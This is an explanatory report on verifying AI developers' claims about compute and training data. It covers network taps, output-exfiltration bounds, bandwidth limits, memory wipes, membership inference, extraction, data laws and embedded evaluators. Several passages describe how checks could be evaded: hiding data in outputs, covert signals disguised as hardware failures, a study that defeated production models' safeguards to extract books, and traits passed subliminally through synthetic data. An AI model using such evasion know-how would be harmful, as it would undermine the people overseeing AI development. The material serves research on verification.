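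Each hash should cover at least about ten tokens. Otherwise, the verifier could work out the text by hashing every likely short phrase until one matched. Hashing larger groups of tokens leaves fewer hashes to store, but the developer has to re-run more work for each challenge. The developer and verifier must also agree on which parts of a message to hash. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists options ranging from the entire packet to the reconstructed content. Cankaya and colleagues hash only the content because their device rewrites the technical fields.

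Nobody has built the complete device yet. Companies already sell or use most of the components, but the researchers' software simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### How much information an output could hide

A developer might still hide the results of secret work inside ordinary-looking answers to users. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes measuring how much information could be hidden this way. The verifier picks a recorded output at random and asks the developer to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less information the output can contain beyond what the inputs and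 the declared model explain.

In information theory, the standard measure of what a prediction leaves unexplained is:

unexplained bits = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability the re-run assigns to the token the developer sent. If the re-run predicts the token with certainty, p is 1 and there are no unexplained bits. If it leaves two equally likely tokens, the developer could send one bit by choosing between them. If it gives no information about a token from a vocabulary of 152,000, the developer could send about 17 bits.

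Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied such checks in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* as a way to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. For one model with 30 billion parameters, their check reduced the amount of data that answers could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token. A 1,000-token answer could then hide about 100 bits, enough for a dozen letters, compared with 17,000 bits without the check.

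Even 0.1 bits per token can be a large leak in a cluster that produces many tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the cluster could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Without the check, sending out the model would take about 20 minutes.

That is a worst case, because chips that spend all their time answering users have no time left for a hidden run. If half of them did hidden work, the other half could still send out the model in less than five days. The check therefore slows the removal of a stolen or secretly trained model but doesn't prevent it.

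The ICML paper describes three ways to do the re-run without exposing secrets. The developer can do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside one the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

### Checking outputs despite numerical noise

Re-running an answer doesn't always reproduce it exactly, because rounding differences can change which token the model chooses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though the software was set to choose the highest-scoring token every time. The paper's method, "divergence from reference", checks whether the differences are small enough for noise to explain.

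A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software usually adds a random number to every score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the random seed, it can add the same numbers and calculate:

gap = highest total in the re-run − total for the token the developer sent

The gap is zero when the tokens match. Rounding causes an occasional small gap, while a different model or different settings cause larger or more frequent ones. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares this average with that from honest runs on trusted hardware. The verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which in practice is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token.

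In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from dishonest runs. The method scored above 0.999 after 300 tokens when the dishonest runs used a version of the model with weights rounded to 4 bits. A subtler change, storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

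The method was weaker when the honest runs came from several types of hardware, because the verifier had to tolerate more noise. For the largest model, the method could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit model after only two tokens. But it doesn't check how the software chose each token, so a verifier looking for hidden messages would still need the first version.

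If repeating a calculation gave exactly the same outputs, the comparison would need no tolerance that a developer could exploit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs when the right conditions are fixed. If the developer records those conditions, the comparison becomes pass or fail. A false record of the hardware or software would tend to cause a mismatch, because it would change the rounding. Cankaya and colleagues list what the developer would have to log, including which requests the chips processed together, the software versions, the random seeds and how the developer divided the model among chips. They also note that DeepSeek has published software for repeatable calculations in V4, apparently with little loss of speed.

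### Bandwidth limits

A verifier can also make hidden training harder by limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange, without examining any content. In a large training run, many copies of a model train on different texts and must combine their weight updates, usually at every step, but copies that answer users don't need to communicate with each other.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each copy would need to exchange about 10^11 bytes per second in training, but only about 10^6 in inference. They then measured smaller models on two servers with two A100s each:

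| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Training designed to communicate less | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB per second |

They suggest a limit of 1 MB per second for this setup. The low-communication method, DiLoCo, let each server train alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results, which cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB per second would still take 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run could send its 10 TB at 2 GB per second in about an hour and a half.

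Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because its monitoring software ran on machines that a developer would control. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so a real system would have to allow for that. Better low-communication methods could narrow the gap between training and inference.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes enforcing the bandwidth limit with a separate device on the cable leaving each pod, a group of chips such as a rack of 72 GPUs. Chips within a pod could communicate at full speed, so a developer could still train a small model there, but a single pod would be far too slow for a large training run.

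*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* develops the same idea more formally. It defines a property called compartmentalization and argues that inference naturally has this property but the training of leading models cannot have it. It then proposes protocols for checking whether a data centre's work has the property.

### Memory challenges and wipes

Bandwidth limits are less effective if a developer has months to move data slowly and store it on the servers. Verifiers could counter this by periodically making the developer erase everything and reload only the declared model.

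To prove that it has erased a server, the developer fills the memory with data that the verifier can predict but nobody can compress. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, with a very short deadline. If the server answers correctly and on time, it must be storing the data, which leaves no room for anything else. The same kind of timed challenge can test whether a server holds a model the developer claims to have loaded.

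Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with this method. Sending enough random data to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the server generates the data itself from a short seed. The value for each location is a hash that depends on earlier values:

value = hash(location number, several earlier values)

A cheater who had deleted a value would have to recompute a long chain of hashes to recover it. In Amodo Design's tests, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within the assumed one-millisecond deadline, so the engineers used only values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recover. This security takes a lot of computation, because the server has to calculate many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. In some tests, it calculated about 2,000 times as many values as its memory could hold.

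The company estimates from measurements on an H200 server that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. Including 15 TB of disk storage could take more than 24 hours, because the disk it tested slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. The developer also has to wipe all the connected devices at the same time, or it could move the secret data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and the company hasn't yet worked out how to wipe them.

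### How reinforcement learning weakens these limits

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning can go to generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. A bandwidth limit designed to permit inference will therefore also permit much of this training.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could divide the work between monitored chips and a much smaller hidden site, and that current prototypes would hardly slow it down. According to the essay, any one of three stricter measures would probably make such training impractical with today's algorithms:

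| Measure | What the essay calls for | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting hidden information in outputs | Less than 0.01 per cent of capacity | Less than 0.5 per cent |
| Wiping memory | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for one tray, without disks |
| Accounting for the chips' work or memory | More than 95 per cent | About 94 per cent of one A100's capacity |

The last result is the best case in Kimpson and colleagues' power measurements, and they have not shown that it is possible across a whole data centre.

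Exactly repeatable inference looks like the most promising way to reach one of these targets. If only 0.01 per cent of the output capacity could carry hidden messages, the 200,000 GPUs in the earlier example would need about four and a half months to send out a 1-terabyte model.

The essay originally described it as an open question whether anyone could develop these measures quickly, but a later addition says this is probably feasible. It estimates that the measures would delay developers by at least a year, unless AI systems were by then speeding up the search for algorithms that need less communication.

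### The first pilots

Two companies are now testing parts of this approach on real hardware. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team there tries to defeat the safeguards. It has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

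Amodo Design's account of the two pilots, published after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, gives no detection rates for either. The company's memory-wipe figures are useful, but they cover only one component and the work is preliminary. The company had to correct its first published results because it had left out part of the security requirement when calculating how long a wipe would take.

Much of the engineering has yet to begin. *Fides*, an open-source software tap for inference, cites Amodo Design's review of 17 strands of work needed for the taps and re-running in Plan A. Only four were active, and seven were not on track.

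### Scale, and activity that never crosses the tap

A tap at the edge of a cluster doesn't prevent a hidden training run inside it. To record that run, the verifier would need taps on the much busier cables between the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each copy of DeepSeek-R1 would exchange about 800 gigabits per second with the other copies during training. That is about twice what the $4,000 hashing arrangement can handle, and a large run would have many copies.

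In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya adds that splitting the light on these cables might leave the signal too weak without amplification. It is also unclear whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration on an inference cluster, which would need far less capacity.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that taps must also intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Equipment can leak signals through radio emissions, power lines or heat, and the developer controls the building. Verifiers would therefore need shielding and physical monitoring as well as taps, along with safeguards against anyone carrying out a disk.

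A developer could benefit from some hidden work even if it could get almost no data out of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a developer could send about 1,000 bits a day out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs by disguising messages as ordinary hardware failures. Sending out a 1-terabyte model that way would take millions of years, but a single bit could be enough to report whether a secret experiment had worked. Messages into the cluster are even harder to control, because users' requests can contain almost anything. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to future work, and suggest that verifiers also check how much of the chips' capacity the declared work used.

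## Testing claims about training data

Re-running training, cryptographic proofs and network taps all need the developer's cooperation. Authors and newspapers usually don't have it, and they often want to know only whether a particular text was used to train a model.

Showing that a developer used a text is much easier than showing that it didn't, or that its published list of sources is complete. If the model reproduces a long passage word for word, that can prove the text was used. Failing to get such a passage proves little, because a model retains recognisable traces of only a small part of its training data. To confirm that a list is complete, a verifier would have to rule out every text that isn't on it. Even proof-of-training-data, in which the developer hands over its full training record, can miss a small amount of secretly added data.

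### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's rules apply to every general-purpose model on its market, including open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must fill in. California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must address.

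| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Names of large public datasets and a general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Websites | The top 10 per cent of domain names scraped, by amount of content | No separate list |
| Size | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what type of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
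| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

A developer can follow the EU template and still leave out a great deal. It has to name only large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of their type that it used. Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books that once circulated freely online, contains about 26 billion tokens if the average book has 130,000. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens, so it could cover Books3 with a general description.

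The size ranges are also too broad to check a compute claim. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.

According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, California's legislature first considered requiring a "description of each dataset" but replaced this with a "high-level summary", recognising that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be a trade secret. The firm points out that some developers may now claim that one collective summary is enough, even if it doesn't indicate who supplied which dataset.

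Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information often doesn't exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. A developer can list the files it downloaded, but a scraped web page rarely states who owns every text and image on it, so even an honest developer might be unable to give a complete list of copyrighted works.

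### What developers have published

The EU rule requiring public summaries of training content took effect in August 2025, but leading developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but left out whole sections.

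Many more summaries appeared as the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 approached. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for example, is dated 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that uses Blankvoort and colleagues' scoring method, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. It has graded 64 of the summaries. None from the six leading developers scored above C+ for either transparency or usefulness, while Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+.

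OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a C+ summary can reveal. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages. Where the template asks for a list of domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no when asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, and added its own box marked "Other". A newspaper could not tell from this document whether OpenAI had scraped its website.

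Vague summaries can still help expose contradictions. In its EU summary, OpenAI says it collected its crawled data between about March 2013 and May 2026. But OpenAI didn't exist until December 2015, and Popular AI reports that OpenAI's California disclosure dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. There may be an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI acquiring older material from someone else, but a regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain the discrepancy.

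The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on 242 points, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, but they can't confirm the answers because they have no access to the data. Bria AI says it trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. This helped its summary earn an A for usefulness, and the grade would be the same if the claim were false.

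Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even an accurate account of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices and reasoning behind it, such as why a developer kept some material and filtered out the rest.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted developers that had not published a summary.

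These requests could produce better summaries, but the AI Office does not plan to test the summaries against the data. The European Commission says the office will check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but not "whether specific content has been used or not". The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily answer rights holders' questions about websites missing from a summary.

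xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that it is asking for ordinary facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to reveal.

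In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still publish their summaries. If xAI wins, states may find it hard to require anything more specific.

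### Tracing datasets to their sources

Many developers train on datasets that others compiled, often from older datasets, and information about the original sources gets lost. In a provenance audit, researchers trace each dataset back to the websites, books or models it came from and record the licence at every stage.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has carried out the largest such audits. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them and had error rates above 50 per cent. A developer who copies a licence from a hosting site in good faith could therefore make a false claim.

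A later audit by the group covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that prohibited commercial use. The compilers had left out their sources' restrictions, knowingly or not.

Permissions also change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. In about a year, sites placed full restrictions on at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl. For the most important and actively maintained sites, the figure was at least 28 per cent. To check whether a developer respected these restrictions, an auditor would need the collection date of each page, which OpenAI's 13-year range does not provide.

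A provenance audit can reveal problems in a dataset that a developer has named, but it can't show that the developer trained on that dataset, or on that dataset alone.

### Membership inference

If the documents don't settle whether a developer used a text, an outsider can test the model using membership inference. Models usually predict texts they were trained on slightly better than similar texts they weren't, so the simplest test is to measure the model's loss on the text and treat a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

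Some texts, such as legal notices full of stock phrases, will have a low loss whether or not the developer used them, so every test produces some false positives. The false positive rate is the share of unused texts that the test wrongly flags. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. A test that catches 5 per cent of used texts with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would correctly flag 5 articles and wrongly flag 99.

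In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests of whether a text was in a model's training data on the fully open Pythia models. In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing, scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Large models usually train on each text in their huge datasets only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Many unused texts also share phrases with used ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

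Stronger tests do better but cost far more. One of the strongest, the likelihood ratio attack, trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, then calculates:

ratio = probability of the observed loss if the text was used ÷ probability of that loss if it was not

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues scaled this attack up to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack clearly beat guessing, but in realistic settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining the model with different random choices could reverse many of the verdicts on individual texts, and some were no more reliable than a coin toss.

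An outsider could hardly run this attack on a leading model, because they would have to train many similar models on similar data, and the developer keeps that data secret.

### Why a comparison set matters

Even a test that seems accurate may not prove that a model was trained on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that a convincing test needs a known false positive rate. To measure that rate, a verifier would have to know how the same model would behave if the developer had left out the disputed text. Only the developer could train the model without that text, and doing so would cost as much as the original run.

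To test whether a developer trained a model on certain texts, accusers usually compare them with texts that the developer can't have used. A newspaper might compare how well the model predicts its older articles with how well it predicts articles published after training ended. If the model predicts the older articles better, the newspaper may conclude that the developer used them. But the newer articles mention people and events that aren't in the training data, so the model would predict them worse even if the developer hadn't used the older ones.

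Duan and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch explained some earlier reports of success. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed the problem more directly in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks*. They built simple classifiers that used only differences between the two sets of texts, such as dates, and no output from a model. These classifiers beat the published attacks on the datasets researchers commonly used.

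A fair comparison is possible if someone has randomly chosen which texts to release and which to hold back, but authors rarely do this. An unpublished draft comes close, but it may be less polished than the final version and therefore harder for a model to predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend two other kinds of evidence: long passages that the model reproduces and random markers that the author planted in advance.

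### Extracting memorised text

A model can memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this without having to generate text thousands of times. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

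probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities, p, that it assigns to each correct next token. If every p were one in ten, a 50-token passage would have a probability of 10^−50. For the passage to have a 50 per cent chance, the p values must have a geometric mean of about 98.6 per cent. Coincidence can't plausibly explain probabilities that high for ordinary prose.

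Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed this 50 per cent mark for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama model with 65 billion parameters passed it for 4.4 per cent. The researchers later got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the whole book from its opening words.

Most books left far less evidence. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey, was 0.13 per cent. Kadrey was one of the authors who sued Meta for taking their books from pirate libraries to train Llama. Failure to extract a book is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

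Extraction also doesn't identify the copy that a developer used. Fans quote popular books online, so a model could learn a famous passage without its developer having the book. This explanation is much less plausible when the model can reproduce hundreds of consecutive pages, but the developer might still have bought the copy legally.

Companies that offer models only through an online service can block such outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these models on the first Harry Potter book. They recovered 76.8 per cent of it almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3. After defeating the safeguards on the other two, they recovered 95.8 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. GPT-4.1's low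 figure may reflect its safeguards more than OpenAI's training data.

### Planting markers in advance

Authors who expect developers to scrape their work can prepare for a better test. The author generates, say, 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in the published text. Once a model comes out, the author measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest:

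p-value = rank of the published string ÷ number of strings

If the developer never used the text, the published string is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. This false positive rate is exact because the author chose the published string at random, and calculating it requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data.

The difficulty is getting the model to remember a planted string. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times. They could detect longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, but the test scored only 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

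Detecting a string in a model's training data may take fewer copies of the string if the model is larger. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using random-looking strings that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect strings that appeared at least 90 times.

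A news site could easily put the same marker string on 90 pages, but a novelist with one book would find it harder. Developers also routinely remove repeated text and gibberish from their data, which could delete the marker and leave the article. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use the work. Markers also can't show whether a developer used anything it collected before the author planted them.

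### Linking one model to another

A developer may falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch when it started from somebody else's weights. Its account of its training data would then be incomplete, and so would its compute figure under the EU's rules.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was built on another. Models tend to memorize texts better when those texts appear later in training, and a model built on another inherits this pattern. The original developer, which knows the order of its training data, measures how well the suspect model predicts texts from different points in that order. If the suspect model predicts later texts better, it probably descends from the original.

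The test does not require a comparison set. If the original developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would favour the later texts only by chance, even if its developer trained it on the same data. Testers can therefore calculate the exact probability of a false match.

The researchers tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, another fully open family. In all but six cases, the probability of a match this strong occurring by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less.

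The researchers also tried to identify a model from its text alone, which took several hundred thousand tokens when they only compared the text with the original training data. A few hundred tokens were enough when they repeated about the last 1 per cent of the original model's training run on reshuffled data and compared the results. A regulator could use either method with help from a developer that suspected a rival of copying its model, but that developer may be the only one with the necessary records.

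### What courts have uncovered

Lawsuits have produced more detailed evidence about training data than any of these tests. In discovery, the stage before a US trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a court can order a developer to produce internal messages, download records and training datasets.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books. According to the judge's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded Books3, along with at least 5 million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen and at least 2 million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books. The judge held that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

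Anthropic agreed to pay a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The list of books was much shorter than the 7 million downloads because many files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books whose copyright had been registered in time. The list identified books Anthropic had downloaded, but working out which books went into which model would have required separate records of the data mixture for each training run.

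*The New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how laborious such inspections can be. The Times started with extraction, and its 2023 complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. The newspaper's lawyers and experts then had to search the training data on computers that OpenAI controlled to find out how OpenAI had used the articles.

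The newspaper's team had spent more than 150 hours on this by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of its work. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the team could no longer use them to show where the newspaper's articles had been used. The newspaper said it had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. An inspector in a verification scheme would want to keep a separate copy of its findings, or at least hashes of them.

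The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, in which the newspaper could look for copied passages.

Legal discovery is better than outside testing at showing that a developer didn't use a text, because experts can search the developer's files. But they can search only what the developer kept and produced. Courts can punish a party that destroys evidence, which gives developers a strong reason to be honest. However, courts usually act only after somebody has sued, often years after the training run.

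### Synthetic and distilled data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, so a model can learn from a source that is not in its own training data. Suppose one model trains on a pirated textbook and then generates a million exercises based on it. A second model that trains only on the exercises may learn much of what the book teaches without training on any of its sentences. Extraction and a test for a marker hidden in the book would probably both find nothing.

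To trace this chain, the EU template asks developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for GPT-6 Astra, but also mentions unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". For models that aren't on the market, the template asks for a general description of their training data where rights holders need it. OpenAI describes what these models do but not what they were trained on.

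The owner of a source can mark it in advance so that training on it leaves a detectable trace. Some AI companies watermark their models' output by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that can be detected only with a secret key. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that a model trained on such text picks up a faint version of the pattern. Given access to the model's weights, they could detect it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The watermark identifies the model that wrote the text, but not the books or websites that model had learned from.

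An auditor could read every line of a synthetic dataset without noticing what a model would learn from it. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the data never mentioned owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or very similar weights, as they often do when a developer uses one of its own models to train the next. The auditor would therefore also need the training records of the model that wrote the data.

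## Auditors, regulators and whistleblowers

The records that would settle most claims about training are on developers' computers. Regulators can demand some of these records, and in late 2026 two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Employees can also reveal things that aren't in the records.

### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer usually knows before training starts whether the model will reach the threshold, because it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data first. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for pretraining, but noted that the rules should clarify how certain a developer must be by then.

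If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

Developers must keep technical documentation for each model and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers compute, training time, energy use and data sources. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

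The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information, and it can fine a developer for a false or misleading answer. If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, request access to source code and appoint outside experts to help.

The Commission could therefore compare a developer's two compute estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend. But it has no power to search a data centre for an undeclared run. The publicly reported uses of its powers so far are the requests for information that the AI Office began sending on 24 August, which check whether developers have the required paperwork.

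### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires these developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties and creates a state office to oversee them.

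Three federal proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), though none had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | What it requires or would allow | Check on compute or data |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, documentation and a public data summary | The Commission can demand records but need not |
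| SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar statements, with incidents reported within 72 hours | None required |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the evaluations cover |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Depends on what the evaluations cover |
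| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on capability growth | Possible, if the evaluators can see the records |

The two state laws therefore mostly require developers to make statements, and, as in the EU, each developer determines for itself whether it has passed the threshold. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to an independent check, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

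### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have given some evaluators more access than any of these laws requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish some information, including compute and training details, because it is commercially sensitive, but evaluators could see it and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the six METR staff company equipment and workspace.

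METR had already been working at Anthropic for two months to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

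Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material, so readers can identify those findings, but they can't repeat METR's calculation.

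This access included compute data, which METR used to study the pace of progress. The assessment doesn't certify how much compute any particular model took, and the data came from Anthropic's own systems.

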